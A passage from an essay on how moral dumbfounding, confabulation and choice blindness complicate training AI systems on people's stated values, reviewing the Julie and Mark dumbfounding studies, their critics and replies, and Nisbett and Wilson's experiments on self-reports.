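# Moral dumbfounding, confabulation and choice blindness as challenges to stated human values

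## From what people say they value to what an AI system is trained on

Moral dumbfounding, confabulation and choice blindness are three ways in which people fail to account for their own judgments. In moral dumbfounding, a person keeps to a moral judgment but can't give a reason for it. In confabulation, a person sincerely explains a judgment, but the explanation is false or unfounded. In choice blindness, a person is shown an answer as their own and doesn't notice that it differs from the one they gave. Psychologists and philosophers have argued over these findings for decades, mostly as evidence about how well people know their own minds. The findings also matter to anyone who wants an artificial intelligence (AI) system to act on human values, because a common way to find out what people value is to ask them.

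Suppose a man hears that his neighbour reads her teenage daughter's diary, and he immediately says, "That's wrong." When asked why, he pauses, then says the girl will never trust her mother again if she finds out. Later he adds that everyone is entitled to some privacy. "That's wrong" is a *verdict*, a judgment that an act is right or wrong, or that one option is better than another. The remark about trust is a *stated reason*, something a person says to support a verdict. The remark about privacy is a *stated value*, a principle or priority that a person says they hold.

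A developer building an assistant for parents could write down the verdict, the reason or the principle, and the choice matters when a new case comes up. The verdict is one labelled example, with no indication of how far it extends. The reason applies to more cases, but it would allow reading the diary whenever the girl will never find out, which the man may not accept. The principle applies to every case but settles few of them, since he may well think that a mother should look if her daughter has talked of suicide.

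The man condemned the neighbour before he mentioned trust. A reason that someone finds after reaching a verdict and then offers as its basis is called a *post-hoc rationalization*. *Confabulation* is a sincere but false or unfounded account of why one judged or chose as one did. The two often go together, and neither is lying. But a reason found after the verdict can still be a good reason for it, just as a proof can be sound even though the mathematician started with a hunch.

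### How a judgment becomes training data

The best-known route from human judgment to AI behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer has a language model write two answers to the same request and pays a person, the *annotator*, to pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which can score any answer, until it mostly scores the answers annotators picked higher than the ones they rejected. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. From then on the reward model stands in for the annotators, who never see most of the answers it scores.

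Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that developers using this procedure assume judgments from different annotators, wordings and settings are interchangeable, so that one label for each pair of answers is enough. Wu also notes that annotation platforms collect a binary label. In the diary example, the developer would have "that's wrong" but not the remark about trust. Other kinds of training material, such as written principles, contain much more explanation.

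### The objection and its three readings

The objection that connects the psychology with the training is short:

1. Developers train AI systems on what people say is right, wrong or better.
2. What people say about such things is often post-hoc.
3. So developers align the systems with people's rationalizations, and miss their values.

The first premise closely matches a plan that researchers have published. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell describe asking people a large number of questions about what they want, training a model of their values on the answers, and optimising the AI system to do well by that model. In a post about the paper with the same title, OpenAI said it hoped to do this and acknowledged that the answers "may be unreliable". Following an analysis by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Li (2026) writes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that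 most widely used systems rest on the assumption that a system that behaves in line with human preferences also behaves in line with human values. However, "what people say" includes their verdicts, reasons and principles, and an argument that discredits their reasons may not discredit their verdicts.

"Post-hoc" is looser still. Critics use it for at least three different claims, and these have different consequences for a developer.

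The mildest problem is a missing reason. If the man learns that the daughter will never find out about the diary, he may still call the act wrong but be unable to give another reason in place of trust. The developer can still use his verdict as training data, but the system will generalize less well because nothing in the data marks which features of the case mattered.

A second claim is that people give a reason, but not the one behind their judgment. A man may say that his neighbour was wrong to read a diary because it damages trust, when his real reason is that he dislikes the neighbour or remembers his own mother going through his letters. If a developer trains a system on the stated reason, the system will apply a false explanation to every new case. This is less safe than recording no reason, because nothing in the record shows that the explanation is false.

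The third, more radical possibility is that the man had no view about diaries until somebody asked. If he had been asked whether a mother ought to know what is troubling her daughter, he might have said yes just as quickly. Psychologists call this a *constructed preference*, which a person forms while answering, so the way the question is asked helps to shape it. In that case the verdict is as doubtful as the reason. Part of what the developer has recorded is an effect of its own question, and there may be no earlier opinion for a better question to uncover.

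Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence for this last claim. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the odds are identical. Their preferences also shift depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference also influences it. Wu calls the corresponding problem in RLHF the "preference construction problem" and explains that more data won't fix it, because pooling many labels cancels out random errors but not a bias caused by the framing of the task. Kanwal and Tran do not deny that people have values. They describe layers of preference, from momentary urges to abstract values such as security and benevolence, and regard the abstract ones as relatively persistent.

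Which claim is true affects what a developer should do, as two suggestions by Irving and Askell show. The first is to ask about particular cases, because people who cannot reliably report the reasoning behind their intuitions may still be able to judge whether one action is better than another. This is a sensible response to missing or mistaken reasons, but it does not help with preferences that people construct on the spot. The second suggestion is to prompt reasoning instead of avoiding it. Asking whether someone prefers A or B in light of a given argument may be more accurate than asking for the preference alone. This should help if people reason badly only because nobody prompts them to reason. If they construct the preference from whatever the question supplies, the argument will also shape the preference they report.

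### What an AI system could be aligned with

The objection concludes that developers "miss" people's values, which assumes some account of what it would mean to capture them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, written at the AI company DeepMind, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things that people confuse when they talk about aligning AI. The definitions in the table are Gabriel's. The right-hand column adds what a developer would have to work from.

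| Target | What the AI system does | What a developer would learn it from |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | The wording of the request |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | The request, plus a grasp of language, culture and circumstances |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows that they prefer | Observed choices |
| Informed (or ideal) preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Observed preferences, after some correction |
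| Interests or well-being | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | Research and opinion on what makes a life go well |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | People's beliefs about good and bad |

Gabriel finds a problem with each of the first five targets. Literal instructions are inadequate, as King Midas found when he got exactly what he asked for, and intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences don't depend on what people say, but many different sets of goals could explain the same behaviour, and people who have had little all their lives may have learned to want little. Developers can't observe informed preferences, and a fully informed person can still want to do harm. Even a person's real interests don't settle what is right, since stealing may be in someone's interest. Gabriel favours principles that are based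 on values and leave some room for the other targets.

Gabriel also concedes that, whatever values ultimately are, an AI system would in practice have to align with some set of *beliefs* about value. People convey such beliefs largely in words, so his preferred target is among those most exposed to the objection.

RLHF is hard to place in the table. Li treats the preferences that developers feed into training as revealed preferences, and an annotator's click is a choice. But Gabriel uses the term for preferences shown in behaviour rather than in expressed opinion, and a click in reply to "which answer is better?" is partly behaviour and partly opinion. The annotator has acted, but only because somebody asked, and does not bear the consequences of the choice.

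*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's last category, values, as too vaguely defined to put into practice. It defines them more narrowly, as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. On abortion, for example, a developer could record support for certain policies (a preference), the label "pro-choice" (a rule), or broad words such as "freedom". Under the narrower definition, the developer would record the test that a person applies when talking to someone who faces the decision, such as whether they can encourage her to make her own choice without pushing an agenda. This is far more informative than a slogan, but it is still people's own report of how they choose, which is the kind of report that the psychological findings put in doubt.

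### Who has made the objection

Critics now direct this worry at training methods such as RLHF, but Muehlhauser and Helm raised it in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), years before RLHF was applied to language models. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI. They imagined a machine that improves itself until nobody can stop it. Somebody would have to set its goals beforehand, and it would take them literally. They compare it to a golem, the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told. A machine told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience for ever. They argue that goals based on other moral theories would produce no better results.

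Muehlhauser and Helm turn to psychology for firmer evidence than thought experiments provide, and begin by stating that people "don't seem to know their own desires and values". They first cite a choice-blindness experiment by Johansson and colleagues, in which people explained why they preferred a face they had in fact rejected. They also describe a patient whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. When his right hemisphere was shown the command "walk", he stood up and walked, then explained, using his left hemisphere, that he wanted a drink from the fridge. On this view, people infer their own desires much as they infer other people's, and are often wrong. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that rule-based moral thinking may also, in most cases, be little more than post-hoc rationalization of emotional reactions.

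The evidence is narrower than the statement it supports. A person who defends the wrong photograph has lost track of a choice and invented an explanation, but the original choice may still have reflected whom they found attractive. A developer who had noted only which face the person first pointed at would have had a sound record. The patient's case likewise concerns his explanation of an act and leaves open what he wanted in general. Both cases support the claim that people report the wrong reasons, but they don't show that there was nothing to report.

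Muehlhauser and Helm don't think so either. They speculate that each person may have something like a "hidden" utility function (a consistent ranking of outcomes) that cruder systems in the brain keep from showing in behaviour. They propose aiming for *idealised values*, what a person would value if better informed and after sound reflection, though they admit that they cannot say which method of idealising is right or whether different people's values would converge. They conclude that human values are hard to *specify*. This is a reason not to write values into a machine by hand, but a much weaker reason not to learn them from people's judgements about many particular cases, and later critics of that approach have needed further arguments.

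One such argument concerns imitation. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) claims that people seldom do what they believe to be immoral, because they redescribe what they do until it looks acceptable. An AI system that copies human conduct would have to copy these false descriptions too. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) starts from a similar premise but is far less alarmed. He cites Muehlhauser and Helm, among others, on the complexity of values and their dependence on context. He adds that most of our values are implicit, so we rely on them without being aware of it and cannot state them fully enough to program them into a computer. But language models absorb values from the patterns in human writing without anybody listing them. If Heylighen is right, the first premise of the objection is too narrow, because novels, quarrels and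 letters of apology contain much more about what people care about than their stated principles do. Such writing also contains plenty of rationalization, and he gives no way to tell how much of it a model absorbs.

Hargadon (2026) makes the bluntest version of the argument in a commentator's blog post, *Why Trying to "Align" AI to Human Values Is a Category Error*. He holds that what we say we value is "already a story", and that human feedback and written principles both align AI to that story. He reasons from a general picture of how the mind evolved and offers no measurements of annotators. He also says little about how the two kinds of training material differ. A written principle is a story in his sense, but an annotator who clicks on the better of two answers doesn't have to give one. The click may still reward whatever feels socially safe, as he also says, but that would be a fault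 in the judgment itself, not in an explanation of it.

Wu makes the case against RLHF more carefully and bases it on experiments, including a new one on people who label AI answers. The older research Wu cites is by Nisbett and Wilson on what people report about the causes of their choices, Johansson and colleagues on swapped photographs, and Haidt on moral judgment. Haidt's work is the most direct challenge to the idea that moral verdicts rest on reasons at all.

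## Moral dumbfounding: verdicts kept without reasons

Until about 2000, most psychologists who studied moral judgment treated it as a kind of reasoning. They followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who gave people dilemmas and graded their arguments. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that might save his dying wife. Kohlberg accepted that feelings play a part in such decisions but thought that reasoning settles them. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that people usually reach a moral verdict by intuition and reason afterwards, mostly because someone wants them to justify it. In his account, they reason like a lawyer defending a client rather than like a judge, as older theories had assumed.

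Haidt defines moral reasoning as conscious mental work that moves through steps towards a verdict. A moral intuition is a verdict that appears in the mind, together with a feeling of approval or disapproval, without the person being aware of having taken any steps. Because only conscious work counts as reasoning, a verdict is an intuition even if the person reached it by applying a principle too quickly to notice. So on Haidt's theory, deliberate argument doesn't produce most moral verdicts, but they may still have an intelligible basis. Haidt also warns against equating intuition with emotion and reasoning with thought, since he regards intuition and reasoning as forms of cognition.

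### The social intuitionist model

Haidt named his theory the *social intuitionist model*. It has six links, which connect a person's intuitions, verdicts and reasoning to each other and to those of other people. The table applies these links to the man who condemned his neighbour for reading her daughter's diary.

| Link | What happens | In the diary example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intuitive judgment | An event triggers an intuition, and a verdict appears | The man hears about the diary and at once thinks it wrong |
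| 2. Post hoc reasoning | The person looks for arguments that support the verdict | He hits on the daughter's trust |
| 3. Reasoned persuasion | The person puts the arguments to someone else, in whom they may trigger a new intuition | His wife had shrugged, but now she pictures the girl finding out and disapproves too |
| 4. Social persuasion | Another person's verdict has an influence without any argument | A friend disapproves simply because he does |
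| 5. Reasoned judgment | The person reaches a verdict by logic, against the first intuition | He concludes that a mother may look if her child is in danger, though it still feels wrong |
| 6. Private reflection | Thinking about the case produces a second intuition that competes with the first | He imagines being the frightened mother, and his disapproval weakens |

Haidt treats the first four links as the core. They give reasons a larger role than the phrase "judge first, reason later" suggests. A person's reasons can change a verdict, though usually someone else's rather than their own. Haidt supposes that they do this by triggering a new intuition in the listener, with logic playing little part. On this account, each person's arguments in a moral conversation affect the other's feelings. Friends tend to converge, partly because they want to agree. When people start with strong and opposite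 intuitions, as in a debate over abortion, arguing has little effect and may drive them further apart.

Kohlberg and his successors concentrated on the fifth and sixth links. Haidt accepts that both exist but expects them to be rare. He thinks people reason their way past an intuition mainly when it is weak and they have mental capacity to spare, and he suspects that philosophers do it more than most. When the intuition is strong, a person may state the reasoned conclusion but still hold the intuition. Private reflection most often starts when people put themselves in someone else's place.

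Most of the evidence in Haidt's article comes from outside moral psychology, such as research on first impressions and on people's habit of looking for arguments on their own side, so he offers the model as a plausible alternative, not as established fact. He also says it describes how people judge, not how they ought to. His evidence on moral judgment includes an earlier study with Koller and Dias, in which Americans and Brazilians judged offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm.

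A correlation like this does not show what caused what, as Haidt himself points out in discussing an opponent's study of abortion. The study found that people who believed that life begins at conception tended to oppose abortion, and the researchers concluded that the belief led to the verdict. Haidt replies that the verdict could just as well have led to the belief. The same problem affects both sides in most of the later dispute about dumbfounding.

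Pizarro and Bloom (2003), in *The intelligence of the moral intuitions*, replied to Haidt that earlier reasoning can train a person's intuitions. A woman might read about factory farms and decide, after weeks of argument with herself, that eating meat is wrong. If she recoils from a steak a year later, before she has had time to think, an observer would see only a quick intuition. Her earlier reasoning produced that reaction, though she may have forgotten many of the arguments by then. So a fast verdict, or one its owner can't explain, may still have had reasons behind it. This is compatible with Haidt's account of what happens in the moment.

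### The interviews about Julie and Mark

The most famous evidence for Haidt's model is a small set of interviews, described in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), in which an interviewer argued with students about shocking but apparently harmless acts. The report came from the psychology department of Lund University in Sweden and was never peer reviewed. Later papers give the number of participants as 30 or 31, all University of Virginia undergraduates. According to *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), this study was the only evidence for moral dumbfounding for almost two decades.

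In the best-known story, Julie and Mark, who are sister and brother, are travelling in France during a college vacation. One night, alone in a cabin near a beach, they decide that it would be interesting and fun to have sex. Julie is already on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. The participant then has to say whether it was OK for them to have sex.

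Most people immediately say no. When the interviewer asks why, they mention the danger of inbreeding, and the interviewer reminds them of the contraception. They then say the two will suffer emotionally, and the interviewer points out that nobody was harmed. Many participants end by saying they can't explain it but just know it's wrong. The researchers looked for other signs of dumbfounding, such as confusion, puzzled frowns, abandoned arguments and unsupported declarations like "It's just wrong".

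Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, quote figures showing that 20% of the participants said the act was OK at the start of the interview and 32% did by the end. In a group of that size, the interviewer had won over about four people. The other 68% still disapproved, which is why dumbfounding seems normal. But to count as dumbfounded, they would also have to lack a reason, and that is much harder to establish than that they kept their view.

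The founding report also included a test with no moral content. The experimenter dipped a sterilised cockroach in a glass of juice and invited the participant to drink the juice. When people refused even though there was no risk of disease, the researchers counted this as dumbfounding too. They had decided in advance that only danger would count as a reason to refuse, but Royzman and colleagues object that not wanting to drink something revolting is also a good reason.

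### Reasons the interview ruled out

The same objection applies to the story of Julie and Mark, and Royzman and colleagues tested it in three studies. They suspected that participants had two kinds of reasons that the interviewer did not accept. Many might not believe the act was harmless, even though the story presented it that way. Others might think incest is wrong even when it does no harm.

They began by asking 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. The students had little trouble believing that the siblings would keep their secret (an average of 83). They were doubtful that the two would never do it again (37), more doubtful that their relationship would not suffer (25), and most doubtful that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20). No student rated all four points above 40, so at least in this group, hardly anyone believed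 the story was harmless.

A defender of the original study could answer that the interviewer's counterarguments were meant to remove such doubts. The second study therefore repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom said the act was not OK. These 21 could add their own reasons or choose from a printed list, which included both harm that would happen and harm that could have happened. The interviewer then went through the precautions in the story and said it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 students who heard this changed their verdict. But the average number of reasons that students chose from the list fell from about two to 0.3, and during the interview 15 of the 21 said they had no strong reason and just felt that the act was wrong.

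By the original standard, this was a successful replication. On the last page of the booklet, however, all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. Many had also withdrawn reasons that the speech did not address. Ten students had said that incest breaks a moral rule, a reason that does not depend on anyone suffering, yet seven of them later said they had no strong reason. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, all of them agreed they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. A few could not say why they had, but most said they had felt under pressure or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

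Royzman and colleagues compare the statement "I have no reason" to a false confession. The comparison is harsh, but their study does show that people can say this while believing things that would justify their verdict. Haidt had given a similar warning about Kohlberg's interviews, writing that a stranger who challenges a person at every turn may produce an unnaturally reasoned kind of judgment. The dumbfounding study also used this kind of interviewer.

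The original interviewer also told participants that an act is not wrong merely because it is disgusting. Yet, as Royzman and colleagues note, Haidt's later work treats purity as one of the foundations of morality. A questionnaire for that theory includes the statement that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. A participant who believed this had a moral reason that the interviewer had dismissed.

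The third study measured how many people could still count as dumbfounded once such reasons were taken into account. Over several weeks, 53 students answered three surveys. In the first, 68% said that what Julie and Mark did was not OK. Four weeks later, they said whether they could believe that the act had done no damage, and whether they thought breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone is harmed or wrong in itself. Only students who believed the act was harmless and thought such violations are wrong only if they cause harm could be dumbfounded, since everyone else had a reason available. Fourteen students met both conditions, and only four of them had condemned the act.

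The researchers interviewed these four. One changed her verdict and another changed her principle. A third said he had only meant to report what society thinks. The fourth admitted the inconsistency but kept both his verdict and his principle. So one person in 53, or about 2%, was dumbfounded, a rate that did not differ significantly from zero. The researchers also used the survey to test Haidt's explanation that people condemn the act because it revolts them. Students who reported more physical disgust were somewhat more likely to condemn it, but disgust no longer made a significant difference once the researchers controlled for whether students believed the siblings' relationship would survive.

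This result is weakened by the possibility that participants believed an act was harmful because they had already judged it wrong. Haidt made the same point about beliefs about when life begins. Royzman and colleagues concede that this may be true of some participants, but reply that the belief is still sincere and still a reason. That is a fair answer to the claim that participants had *no* reason, but it does not show that the reason produced the verdict.

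The other problem is whether a rule counts as a reason. If someone says "It's wrong because it's incest", Haidt takes this as repeating the verdict, while Royzman and colleagues take it as applying a principle. In their third study, students who made such bare declarations were also more likely to say that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself, which suggests that at least some of them meant the declaration as a principle. When the researchers asked students who held this view to explain it, about 71% mentioned bad consequences in general. Both readings have some merit. A rule against incest does more than repeat one verdict, because it predicts what a person will say about other siblings, but a person can hold the rule firmly without knowing what it is for.

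*A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) proposes that people can condemn Julie and Mark for taking a risk, a reason consistent with everything in the story. People likewise blame a drunk driver who gets home safely, because he could have harmed someone. The interviewer's reminder that nobody was harmed does not answer this objection.

In their first experiment, 238 people read about Julie and Mark, whom the researchers had made first cousins so that fewer readers would give the most severe rating. They also read about Jennifer, a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse. The more likely participants thought it was that an act could have had harmful consequences, the more wrong they found it. The correlation was 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for Jennifer, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

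The next experiments added ratings of emotion, and their results support the researchers' explanation less than the paper's title implies. In the story about the cousins, wrongness correlated more strongly with disgust (0.80) than with perceived risk (0.61). Disgust was also the stronger predictor in four of the other five stories. Stanley and colleagues allow that feelings may matter, but argue that risk and disgust are so closely correlated that earlier studies could have mistaken one for the other.

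To test whether thoughts of risk change verdicts, Stanley and colleagues had some of 636 people read about three ways the act could have gone wrong, such as relatives finding out, while others read about three irrelevant differences, such as the cabin being in the mountains. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average wrongness rating for the cousins was 5.04 in the first group and 4.57 in the second. For Jennifer, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11. These effects are small, but unlike the correlations, they show the direction of influence. They also leave most of the condemnation unexplained, since people who read about irrelevant differences condemned the acts too. Nobody in these experiments had to defend a verdict against an interviewer, so the results show that thoughts of risk can influence people, but not that dumbfounded people were relying on them. Stanley and colleagues add that many people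 find it hard to put thoughts about risk into words. If so, some of those who looked dumbfounded may have had a reason they could not express.

### Counting the dumbfounded again

McHugh, a psychologist at the University of Limerick, has led most of the research in defence of dumbfounding. In 2017 his group repeated the original interview, observed dumbfounding again, and developed a computer version of the task. In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) examined the rules Royzman's team had used to exclude people. They mainly argue that agreeing with a reason is different from having acted on it. In their example, John suggests a swim and Pat says no, because changing and drying off is too much effort. John adds that the beach will be crowded anyway because of a surfing competition, and Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!" Pat endorses the reason, but it played no part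 in his decision. Similarly, a student who ticks a box to say that incest might damage a relationship could be endorsing a reason that played no part in their judgement.

They therefore excluded only participants who had both endorsed a principle and mentioned it themselves when they first explained their verdict. In two of the three studies they added a test for the harm principle. They reasoned that anyone who really condemns Julie and Mark because someone could get hurt should also object to boxing and contact sports. Participants read the story and some counterarguments online, then a statement that Julie and Mark had harmed no one, followed by a question about how what the two did could be wrong. Participants could answer that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they had a reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Only the last answer counted as dumbfounded.

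| Participants who gave the dumbfounded answer | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| After excluding all who endorsed a principle, as Royzman and colleagues did | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| After excluding only those who also mentioned it | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
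| With the boxing and sports test added | not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

To show that their rule was more accurate, McHugh and colleagues looked at the participants who had answered that there was nothing wrong. These people did not condemn the act, so they cannot have condemned it because of a principle, yet the 2015 rule excluded 53% to 56% of them for having a reason to condemn it. The new rule excluded 5% to 8%, and the sports test lowered that figure a little further.

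This shows convincingly that people endorse principles that do not govern their verdicts, but it is weaker evidence for the new rule. The researchers could measure false exclusions only among people who approved of the act, who cannot be dumbfounded in any case. Nobody knows how often either rule wrongly excludes people who disapprove. A rule that excluded no one would also score perfectly on this measure, so a low rate of false exclusions must be weighed against the opposite mistake of counting people as dumbfounded when they did have a reason. For example, someone may believe that the siblings will suffer but not think to type it.

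The sports test, which checks whether people apply the harm principle consistently, is also very demanding. Only one of the 111 people in the second study passed it and had also both endorsed and mentioned the principle. But a person can, without contradiction, object to the risk that siblings take with their family and accept the risks that boxers agree to. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold narrower principles about harm that their test could not detect.

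Their stronger point is that Royzman's team, by pointing out an inconsistency to the four students it interviewed and inviting them to revise their answers, put pressure on them to appear consistent. If social pressure can make people look dumbfounded, it can also make them stop looking dumbfounded. The critics' own studies took place online, without an interviewer, and still found dumbfounded answers. But the page where participants chose their answer stated that no one was harmed. A cooperative reader could have taken this to mean that harm was no longer an acceptable answer, just as the students in 2015 had taken the interviewer's speech.

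Much of the apparent disagreement is about which denominator to use. In the largest of the 2020 studies, nine people counted as dumbfounded under the 2015 rule. They make up 11% of the 84 who remained eligible but only 1.8% of the full 502, and 1.8% is almost exactly the 2015 result of one in 53. The two teams' data are therefore closer than their conclusions, which differ on whether a person who endorses a principle without mentioning it has a reason.

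Both sides also rely on comparing the rate of dumbfounding with zero, which is weak evidence. McHugh and colleagues point out that the four cases before the interviews would have differed significantly from zero, while the one remaining case did not. With 53 people, such a test cannot distinguish a phenomenon that never occurs from one that is merely uncommon. A single case in 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. In a large online survey, the rate of dumbfounded answers will almost always exceed zero, because some people click the easiest option to finish. McHugh and colleagues recognise the problem of lazy answers and count only explicit admissions, but an admission on this page takes a single click, whereas anyone who claims to have a reason must type it.

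They conclude that dumbfounding is real but less common than the first reports suggested. In all three studies, more people claimed to have a reason than admitted to having none. Stanley and colleagues report that the rate also varied widely in earlier work. In a study by Haidt and Hersh, between 7% and 60% of participants were dumbfounded, depending on the story and on participants' politics. It therefore makes little sense to speak of a single rate of moral dumbfounding.

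### A verdict learned without its reasons

If some people do keep a verdict without a reason, the source of that verdict needs explaining. Haidt attributes it to a flash of feeling, and Pizarro and Bloom would add forgotten reasoning. McHugh and colleagues have since proposed an account called *moral judgment as categorization*. On this view, judging an act wrong means putting it in a category, through the same mental processes people use to sort animals into dogs and cats. People learn the category from examples, and with practice they apply it automatically.

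They can do so without ever using the word "wrong". In one illustration, a colleague, Sam, starts repeating something another colleague, Alex, told him in confidence. The listener feels uncomfortable, changes the subject and decides to be careful around Sam in future. She has treated his behaviour as a breach of trust, though she has not said so even to herself. After enough experiences like this, she will recognise the next breach immediately. People can also learn a category by deliberately applying a rule repeatedly until it becomes automatic, so the theory can accommodate Pizarro and Bloom's argument.

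Taboos are a special case because people hardly discuss them. Children learn that incest is wrong from silence, embarrassment and disgust, and few ever hear an argument about it. McHugh and colleagues mention a 2016 petition to the Scottish parliament to legalise incest between consenting adults, which the committee rejected in less than a minute without debating the arguments. People who learn a category this way will apply it with confidence but have little to say when asked to justify it. Learning disgust and condemnation together would also explain why the two go together in the experiments, even if disgust does not cause the verdict each time.

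If this is right, dumbfounding should not be limited to sex, cannibalism or Western students. McHugh and colleagues tested this with participants in China, participants in India, and a third group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Most participants judged four stories. Two involved taboos (Julie and Mark, and the corpse in the laboratory), and two did not (Heinz and the drug, and a man who pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people). About half of the 42 Chinese students who judged all four stories gave a dumbfounded answer at least once, as did about half of the 181 Indian participants. Some of these answers were about the stories without a taboo.

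"At least once" makes the result sound bigger than it is. If each of four stories independently dumbfounded 16% of people, about half of them would be dumbfounded at least once. These figures are therefore compatible with roughly the rate that earlier online studies found for Julie and Mark alone. The dumbfounded answers to Heinz and the trolley matter more for the theory, because such stories are not especially disgusting and people do argue about stealing to save a life. Neither disgust nor the silence around a taboo can therefore be the whole explanation. The categorization account is consistent with these answers, because any verdict may become habitual without its reasons. But an account that fits so many cases needs a sharper test, such as whether people are dumbfounded less often by acts they have heard others discuss.

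Another possible test is to give people a second mental task, such as remembering something, while they answer. In 2020, McHugh and colleagues suggested that this kind of *cognitive load* might make dumbfounding more common. The test is a good way to find out whether giving a reason takes effort, but it could not settle what the verdict rests on, because Haidt and a rationalist would both expect people under load to give fewer reasons. Haidt would say they have less capacity to invent reasons, and a rationalist would say they have less capacity to put into words the reasons they already hold.

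Throughout these studies, people's verdicts were much steadier than their reasons. None of the students who heard the interviewer's speech in 2015 changed their verdict, though most gave up the reasons they had just chosen. In the largest online study, only seven of 502 people switched from wrong to right or the reverse after reading the counterarguments. If someone drops a stated reason so easily, their verdict probably didn't depend on it. That is grounds for distrusting the reason but not yet the verdict, which may rest on a sense of risk, a rule or long practice, none of which the person can easily put into words.

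## Confabulation: reasons that did not produce the verdict

A dumbfounded person admits to having no reason, but most people give one when asked, and it is hard to tell whether that reason produced their judgment. Asking again doesn't help, because a person who confabulates is sincere and will repeat the same answer. Nobody can directly observe what caused a single judgment either, so experimenters control one of the causes. They randomly assign people to two groups and give both groups the same task, except for one small detail that nobody is likely to suspect. If the groups judge differently on average, the detail must have influenced some of them. The experimenters then ask people why they judged as they did. If nobody mentions the detail, and people deny its influence when asked directly, at least some of them are wrong about their own judgment.

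The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made this method famous. In one study they describe in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at the answer to a later question. A student who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, might think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. The eight hints doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, on average, from 10% to 20%. When the students explained their answers, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could still remember them.

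The experimenters know that some of the explanations are wrong, but they can't tell which ones. If 10% of people give the expected answer without a hint, about half of the students who gave it after a hint would have done so anyway. One of them may really have thought of Tide because his mother used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. For some words, nobody reported an influence, while for others the number who did was up to 2.4 times the number the hints had probably influenced.

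### Four pairs of stockings

In the best-known of these studies, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They thought they were taking part in a consumer survey, and had to say which pair was of the best quality and why. Nisbett and Wilson had tried to influence people's choices with the smell of the stockings. This didn't work, but they noticed that people favoured stockings on the right, preferring the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one.

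Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have played a part, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood the question or were talking to a madman. A larger study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found that position mattered.

People also made the opposite mistake. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the effect.

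Nisbett and Wilson explain both mistakes in the same way. When people say why they did something, they look for a plausible cause, using theories of behaviour they share with everyone around them, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has probably worked out why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly dislikes was there. People leave out the position of the stockings because it isn't a plausible reason for liking them, and they mention the filthy crib because it is a plausible reason for being moved by a baby's death.

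If this is right, an outsider who knows only the bare facts should be able to explain a person's judgment as well as that person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, and had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, then reported how each fact had affected each judgment. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effect such facts would have.

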